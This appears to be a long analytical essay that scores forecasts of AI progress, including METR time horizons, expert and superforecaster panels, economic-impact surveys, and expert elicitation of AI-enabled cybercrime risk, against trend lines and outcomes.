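In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, so the original trend line was too low by a factor of almost four. (METR had rounded 196 days up to seven months, but the exact figure would have given about 9 hours, which isn't much better.) The line based on models since 2023 comes very close, but nobody could have drawn it in March 2025. METR's data contained a hint of a faster pace by then, but it rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the trend.

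Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would have given 47 hours instead of 27. The two doubling times can differ because the 27-hour result comes from newer, harder tasks than the one-hour result, and because the model that reached 27 hours may have come out some time before November.

The choice of tasks affects the slope as well. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because its estimates for old models went down and those for new ones went up. Uncertainty in the human times has less effect on the slope. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for it, the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves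 are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Forecasts of the growth rate are therefore safer than forecasts of a particular number of hours.

### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. By then METR had published all three doubling times from its January update, so comparing the forecasts with them doesn't require hindsight. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. The table compares the median answers with simple extrapolations from 1.5 hours.

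| Forecast | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours | Never |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours | 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | 2027 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 10.9 hours | 2026 |
| Expert median | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecaster median | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public median | 3 hours | 2037 |

METR calculated those doubling times for 50% horizons, but it describes the 80% trend as very similar. Starting the extrapolations on 20 April also favors the panel, because the model that held the record had come out earlier.

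Both expert and superforecaster medians were slightly below the slowest of the three lines, and they already looked low before the survey closed. On 8 May METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so models had more than seven months to gain the remaining 20 minutes or so needed to reach the medians. The November results suggest that they have gained much more. If the ratio between the two horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. That is a rough conversion between different sets of tasks, and the question doesn't resolve until the end of December, but the medians and the slowest trend line both look too low.

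The two expert medians also imply very different growth rates. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, while going from there to eight hours in 2030 means doubling every 29 months at the fastest. Someone who expected progress to slow sharply in 2027 could hold both views, and the medians of two separate questions needn't come from the same people. But it seems at least as likely that many panelists never worked out the growth rate their forecasts implied. An organiser could show each panelist the implied doubling time and let them revise.

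### Other scored forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the same panel, compared a wider set of forecasts with what happened over the past 18 months. The table lists some of the results from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

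| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

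Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, and most of the panel's were even lower. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated progress. Todd suggests that when they say "six months", readers should assume six to 18 months.

This scorecard is informal. Todd chose the forecasts, including some of Todd's own, and didn't compare any of them with a trend line chosen in advance. It also covers a period when progress sped up, which favors forecasters who expected a lot from AI. Some forecasts were about right or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

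Todd's explanation of the misses is more useful than the tally. In early 2025 forecasters could see both an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and Todd often put the forecast halfway between them. Progress then followed the faster trend. Such a compromise limits the worst possible error, but it has the drawback Morgan sees in averaging experts with different models. If two trends lead to 7 hours and 25 hours, the average of 16 fits neither. An organiser can avoid this by asking each expert how likely each trend is to continue, and what would happen if it did.

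Metaculus has a better record on AI, at least by its own analysis. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the median of its users' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. For another 88 questions, about quantities and dates, Metaculus averaged the Brier score over every possible threshold. The two versions scored 0.096 and 0.103, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely.

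None of the baselines in that analysis is a trend line, however. The baseline for yes-or-no questions is to answer 50% every time, which scores 0.25 and is easy to beat if most of the events don't happen. Someone who always states the true base rate *b* gets an average score of *b*(1 − *b*). If 29% of the events had happened, a forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored 0.206, about the same as the users' median. When critics called its forecasts little better than chance, Metaculus fairly replied that even good forecasters score poorly on hard questions. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The users' score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but it doesn't show that they did better than a trend line would have. The questions also covered laws, funding and company strategy, so the scores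 only partly measure how well the users forecast capabilities.

### Choosing which trend to continue

Judgment may still be useful, given the records so far. Forecasters have to choose whether to fit a trend line to seven years of past data or two, and some have chosen well.

In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that it would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year if it followed the long-run trend. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and so forecast 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40. METR's figure is 27 hours with a month of the year left.

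Cotra abandoned the January forecast in March, however, after METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have supported a much smaller change. The March forecast may still be right about tasks like METR's old ones, since the 27-hour figure comes from a newer set. But judged by METR's published figure, the January forecast now looks better than either the long-run trend or the March revision.

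Traders made a similar adjustment in *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a small prediction market set up in 2025. Its median was at one point a little under 12 hours, while the seven-month trend implied about 8. The traders were right to expect faster growth but still underestimated it, since Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. Because the market had so few traders, it is only weak evidence that crowds can choose between trends.

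Other forecasts overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. That might have meant an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, included a curve on which the doubling time kept shrinking. The curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the record was still 1.5 hours the following April. Always picking the faster trend would therefore have been a poor strategy in 2025 and a good one in 2026, which is another reason to be wary of a standard correction for experts' shared bias.

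### Seeing when a benchmark will run out

An exponential trend line also continues past the point where the test can measure reliably. METR's January task set had 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra counted 19 software tasks of that length, and Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

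A person who knows the benchmark can tell when it is running out of hard enough tasks by counting the ones that the best models still fail. In January 2026, an expert could have told an organiser that any question about a 30-hour time horizon depended on METR writing longer tasks in time. METR did write them, but a panel that didn't know about this dependence would have forecast only the models' progress, and not whether METR would be able to measure it.

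The 100% ceiling on benchmarks scored in percentages changes the shape of the trend. Suppose a model's score has risen from 2% to 4% in six months, and someone wants to forecast the score two years from now.

- Adding two points every six months gives 12%.
- Doubling the score every six months gives 64%, and an impossible 128% six months after that.
- Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by the same factor every six months gives 42%, and the line flattens as it nears 100%.

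The third method is usually the most sensible. Todd admits that he thought more like the first, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12% when it was more like one from 10% to 20%. Organisers can correct that mistake without an expert by giving the panel a properly drawn trend line before it starts. Experts are more useful at the top end of the scale, where scores may stall below 100% because some benchmark questions have wrong answer keys or are beyond any current method.

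### Telling whether the rate is changing

A panel could add the most value by warning that a trend is about to change, which requires understanding what drives it. For example, in early 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It argued that they would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that spending could not keep growing so quickly once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

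By November the slowdown had not happened. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year. The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so the plausible causal argument behind it may still prove right, but for 2026 the plain trend line was more accurate.

There is also a causal argument in the other direction, that AI speeds up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up since October 2025 to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Staff at AI companies have evidence about this that isn't in any public trend line, which is the best argument for putting some of them on a panel. But they might have to keep it confidential, since Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. They could then give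 a forecast but not the reasons others would need to judge it.

Forecasting questions are also hard to word clearly. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that asked, among other things, about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. They defined this as faster growth in "effective compute", which is roughly computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that even with this definition, some participants' written reasons suggested they had understood the question differently.

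Even a clear answer depends on the measure used. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially is partly a claim about the scale. The time horizon is one example. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes far more improvement. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in that period may come from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. This can't explain the growth since then, which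 happened entirely above 30 minutes.

### From benchmarks to real work

The gap between tests and real work affects trend lines too. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and that AI does worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the METR trend with figures OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon Naam calculated for METR-style tasks was 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The OpenAI horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

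Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a separate index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse. Correcting for both might shrink the 33-fold gap considerably, but the corrections would have to be very large to close it. METR's newest tests also suggest a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

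It is more useful to ask a panel how much the next gain in benchmark scores will improve AI's performance on workplace tasks than to ask it to forecast the scores themselves. The trend line for workplace performance is short, people who use AI at work see relevant evidence every day, and workplace performance has already diverged from benchmark scores. OpenAI and Google could make the forecasts easy to check by publishing the same internal figures every quarter.

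## Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy and society

AI's effects on revenue, jobs and public opinion depend on what the models can do and on what customers, employers and governments do with them. A forecaster can therefore be right about the models and wrong about the effects. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, ran a survey in which the same people forecast both.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

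The survey asked for predictions about the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest. The 421 forecasters came mostly through X and the newsletter, so they were self-selected. 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

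| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
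| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for all five benchmarks were closer to the outcome than a forecast of "no change" would have been, and two were almost exact. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did much worse. This group may have done better because its members expected fast progress and progress that year was fast. But those in the group who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than the rest.

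The FrontierMath result also involved some luck, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, after the survey had opened. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. On Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The forecasts of effects were worse. The median revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure. The forecast rise in public concern was seven to nine times the actual rise, depending on which 2024 polls supply the starting value, so a forecast of no change in concern would have been far more accurate. Because the two errors were in opposite directions, no single correction for optimism or pessimism about AI would have fixed both.

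Two questions are not much evidence, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the effects forecasts. Each benchmark has a maximum score (100% on four of them and an estimated 1.8 on RE-Bench), which limits how much a forecast can underestimate the result, while revenue has no ceiling. A better comparison uses the 80% confidence ranges that some forecasters gave. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer. The figure was 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue, so only revenue fell below the benchmarks. But the 111 people who gave a range for revenue were all forecasting the same number, so this is one test of the group's calibration, not 111.

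The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. As in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk, people had underestimated how much a model could help non-experts.

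A fourth question, on models' ability to persuade people, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. The ratings depend on a company's rules as well as its models, and the company can change the rules. An organiser who wants to know about the risk itself would do better to base the question on a test that outsiders can run.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Epoch considers several explanations. The first is that people misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a year). The total is lower when a company is growing. But only two of the 33 forecasters who explained their answers clearly had the total in mind, while nine mentioned annualised revenue and the rest were vague.

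Part of the $14 billion error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and reduced the error by about $6 billion.

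The remaining $8 billion or so came from faster growth than people had extrapolated. Many forecasters assumed revenue would continue to grow two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. A panel's forecast and a trend line would both have been too low, as was the superforecasters' later revenue forecast that Todd scored.

Epoch also suspects that forecasters did worse on real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The individual questions don't fit this explanation very well. FrontierMath was only weeks old when o3 came out, so it had almost no history, yet the forecast was nearly perfect. On public concern, forecasters had most of a year's polling and would have been more accurate if they had repeated its results. More data would still help, but forecasters also need to use the data they already have.

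### What economists expect

Revenue is an early and fairly direct effect of AI. The most detailed forecasts of its effects on the whole economy come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited.

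Participants read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the *moderate* scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days.
- In the *rapid* scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The scenarios describe what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Each participant gave a probability for each scenario and forecast each economic outcome both overall and under each scenario. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows their median forecasts.

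| Outcome in the United States | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
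| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

The median economist expected slower growth than the United States had between 1951 and 1973, even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030. The AI specialists expected faster growth, 5.3% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario, but no group's median came near the 30% that some writers have discussed. The economists' most common reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth rates.

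The overall growth forecast is almost the same as a forecast of "no change", and most official and private forecasts for the period are only slightly lower, at about 2%. The median economist's own 10th-to-90th percentile range for 2030 was 1% to 4%, so one result won't show whether 2.5% was a better forecast than 2.4%.

The forecasts for each scenario contain more new information, but they are easy to misread. Economists expect 59.2% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. With about 270 million adults, the difference is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. The difference between two conditional forecasts therefore can't all be attributed to AI.

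### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Suppose two economists, Ana and Ben, both think that growth will be 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. Ana gives rapid progress a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Their overall forecasts are:

Ana: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 2% = 2.8%

Ben: 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%

They disagree only about AI. Now suppose Ana also gives rapid progress a 10% chance, but expects growth of 5.5% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is still 2.8%, but now they disagree only about economics. News about the next AI model could help settle the first disagreement but not the second.

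Ana may also be unsure. Even if someone guaranteed rapid progress, she might think growth could be anywhere from 2% to 9%, and that uncertainty would remain even if Ben agreed with her about everything.

Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probability distributions for growth to 2030 and split the variance of the combined distribution into four parts. They treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

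| Source of variation in the growth forecasts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about economics. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

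The last share is so small because the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point of growth, and their probabilities for rapid progress typically differed from their average by about 8 percentage points. Disagreement about AI therefore moved a typical growth forecast by about 0.08 points, while disagreement about growth within a scenario moved it by about 0.6. A group that included people who consider explosive growth likely could produce a very different split, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views. Cunningham could still be right about the wider public debate.

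Merging two scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. An economist who was sure of slow progress and one who was sure of moderate progress would count as agreeing about AI, and any difference in their growth forecasts would count as disagreement about economics. Economists did disagree about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, which suggests that the merger misclassified roughly two percentage points of the variance as disagreement about economics. Participants may also have interpreted "rapid" differently, though their written reasons suggest they mostly pictured the same thing.

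The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered some of the same questions in February 2026, and its results support the main finding. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the original study's participants did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

The large share of individual uncertainty matters as much to an organiser as the dispute with Cunningham. If every economist is unsure what growth will be, recruiting more economists won't make the answer much more certain. That share varies with the questions, however. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the panel's first three surveys to disagreement between experts.

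### AI at work

Before AI can change economic growth, people have to use it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, and the median forecast was 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

The first of those forecasts can now be compared with data. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that the share rose steadily from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2025 figure must have been between those two, so the expert median was slightly too low.

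But the experts were also given a wrong starting figure. Murphy and colleagues explain in a footnote that the survey put the share in late 2024 at 2%, based on an early version of a study that later revised its estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts forecast that the share would double within about a year. Doubling from 4.1% would have given 8.2%, which is more than the share had reached even by mid-2026. Their forecast was therefore a little too low for the level and much too high for growth, because the low starting figure and the high growth forecast nearly cancelled out. Scoring only the level would give the experts too much credit.

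Stale figures also affected the AI Digest revenue question, but in that case the forecasters underestimated growth. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking for a growth rate as well as a level, and by letting forecasters revise their answers if the starting figure changes.

The choice of data matters too. Karger and colleagues gave their participants another figure for 2024, 3.35%. TechInformed reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated 5.2% for January and February 2026. The panel's question allows either a later edition of the original study or a similar study chosen by an expert committee, so the committee's choice could decide whose forecast looks best.

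The later forecasts can now be compared with projections of the recent trend. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year as it did between late 2024 and mid-2026, it will be about 8% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2030. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be about 9% and 19% on those dates. The panel's medians of 8% and 18% are close to the second projection, although the experts had the wrong starting point.

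AI can also be widely used while saving little work time overall. In mid-2026, 39% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. It assisted 6.3% of work hours but saved only 2.2% of work hours, according to the FRED Blog. The savings figure is based on workers' own estimates, which may be unreliable. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

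### Which effects questions suit a panel

AI companies' revenue over the next year belongs in the middle band. The median AI Digest forecast was $14 billion too low, but a forecast of no change would have been about $26 billion too low. People who know about signed contracts or planned products may also have information that past growth doesn't reflect. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the 2026 survey, which includes revenue again, so there will soon be another result to score. The organisers should give forecasters an up-to-date starting figure this time.

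The share of work hours that AI assists is another good candidate over a year or two, provided that the question names one data series. So is data-centre construction, because specialists can find out which projects have power and permits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 92 gigawatts for the world's largest data centres by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency's free projection was 62 to 108, with a midpoint of 85. The panel will have been worth its cost on this question only if its forecast is clearly closer to the actual figure than the agency's.

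On some questions, experts have so far forecast little more than "no change", which an organiser could do without a panel. One such question is how concerned the public will be about AI. Another is what share of new hires at leading technology companies will have a year's experience or less. The median expert expects that share to stay near its current 7% until 2040, but it was 15% as recently as 2023, so "no change" isn't a safe forecast.

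Nobody can yet know how fast the economy would grow in 2050 under rapid AI progress. No one has a record of scored forecasts on anything similar, and rapid progress may never happen. AI's eventual place on the "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their impact on society, is even harder to score because it is a matter of opinion. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 in summer 2025 to 7.89 in spring 2026. Such surveys are a reasonable way to track expert opinion, but they don't show whether the newer opinion is more accurate.

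Better data could bring parts of the growth question into the middle band. Economists disagree mostly about what happens once AI is capable, so the data should measure that step. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes public data on AI use by occupation and task, drawn from nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026. Researchers could match these data with employment and wage figures for the same occupations. A panel could then forecast how hours and pay will change over the next year in the occupations where AI use has grown fastest, compared with similar occupations where it has grown less.

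Economists could forecast how employers will respond to AI over the next year, and a few rounds would show whether any of them predict better than a trend line. The results wouldn't prove that AI caused the changes, because occupations that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in other ways. Testing for causation would require employers to introduce AI tools to randomly chosen teams first and publish what happened to output, hours and hiring. Experts could forecast those results before each trial began.

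## Expert panels on near-term AI harms

Official statistics will eventually show how good the economists' forecasts were. Other panels have estimated how much harm AI will do over the next few years, for instance through cyberattacks or by concentrating power in a few companies, and nobody has yet been able to score those estimates. Some never will be scored, because they describe hypothetical cases, such as a criminal group whose AI model can solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty. An organiser has to judge these panels on weaker evidence, such as whether the experts understood the question and whether their answers are consistent with one another.

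### The Delphi method and IDEA

Most of these panels use some version of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity makes experts less likely to accept a weak argument because someone famous made it. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). For a US study of accident risks at five nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

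IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure. As is usual for a structured panel, panelists make private estimates, hold a discussion, and then make second private estimates, which are combined mathematically.

A traditional Delphi study is designed to bring experts towards agreement. The discussion in IDEA is meant only to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and experts are free to still disagree afterwards.

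Experts using IDEA also give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Cooke's method fixes that confidence at 90%, but under IDEA the experts choose it. Suppose two experts both give a range of 10% to 40% with a best guess of 20%, but the first is 90% confident in the range and the second only 50%. The second expert is much more uncertain, although the ranges are identical. A simple way to compare them at 90% confidence is to stretch the second expert's range around the best guess by 90/50, or 1.8, which gives 2% to 56%.

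### From a benchmark score to a probability

AI companies publish scores on cybersecurity benchmarks, but nobody can tell the risk of a successful crime from a score alone. In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to connect the two with an IDEA workshop (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks that also appeared in the AI Digest survey. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five.

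For each task, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malicious software and deploying it against a large company. Professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%, and the experts started from that figure.

The researchers invited 20 experts, and nine took part, split into two groups. The researchers dropped the answers of two who had misread the question. Two more left halfway through, so the first two rows of the table come from seven people and the other three from five. The averages use the experts' second estimates.

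| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A's average | Group B's average | Overall average | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% | 25.5% and 30% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% | 27% and 45% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% | 30% and 45% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% | 33% and 60% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% | 38% and 75% |

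Across both groups, estimates for the hardest task averaged 58%, but no expert's estimate was within 11 points of that. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition tasks are tidy, isolated puzzles, while a real operation involves many connected problems that such a model might not help with. The same gap between benchmarks and real work makes trend lines hard to interpret. Learning that the experts disagreed about this was probably more useful than the average.

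Discussion brought people closer together within each group but did little to close the gap between the groups. On the four-hour task, the groups' averages were 18 points apart before discussion and 25 points apart afterwards. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about how closely it resembled a real network. The five final answers are therefore closer to two opinions than to five independent ones. If everyone had been in one group, they might have agreed on a single figure, and the organiser might not have noticed how much depended on one argument.

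The estimates rise with the AI's ability, as expected, but the procedure may have exaggerated the rise. Everyone saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt pushed to raise their answer each time. An organiser could avoid this by shuffling the tasks or giving different levels to different experts. The experts also had only 15 minutes per task, and the scenario left out basic details they asked about, such as how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had.

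By the end of 2025, the best score on Cybench had reached 82%, so the most capable model considered in the workshop was no longer very hypothetical. The 58% estimate is still untested, because nobody counts how often criminal groups with such a model try and fail.

### Multiplying through a chain of estimates

The workshop covered only one step of a crime. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to estimate the yearly harm from a whole type of attack. They split it into four factors:

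expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

The researchers first estimate each factor without AI, using historical records where they exist. Experts then estimate what each factor would be if criminals had AI, for about five levels of AI ability. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times across all the experts to get a range for the total.

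Here is an invented example. If 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is:

100 × 20 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50 million a year

Now suppose that each of the four numbers could be three times too high or three times too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Unrelated errors partly cancel out. If there are *n* factors, *k* is the error factor for each one, and *r* is the correlation between their errors on a logarithmic scale, the combined error factor is:

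*k*^√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

| Correlation between the four errors | Combined error factor | Range around $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | $5.6 million to $450 million |
| 0.3 | 21 | $2.4 million to $1 billion |
| 1 | 81 | $0.6 million to $4 billion |

Even in the best case, the top of the range is 81 times the bottom. Multiplying best guesses also understates the average loss, because a loss can be far above the best guess but can't fall below zero. The average loss in this example is about $122 million if the errors are independent, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and stay within a factor of three 90% of the time.

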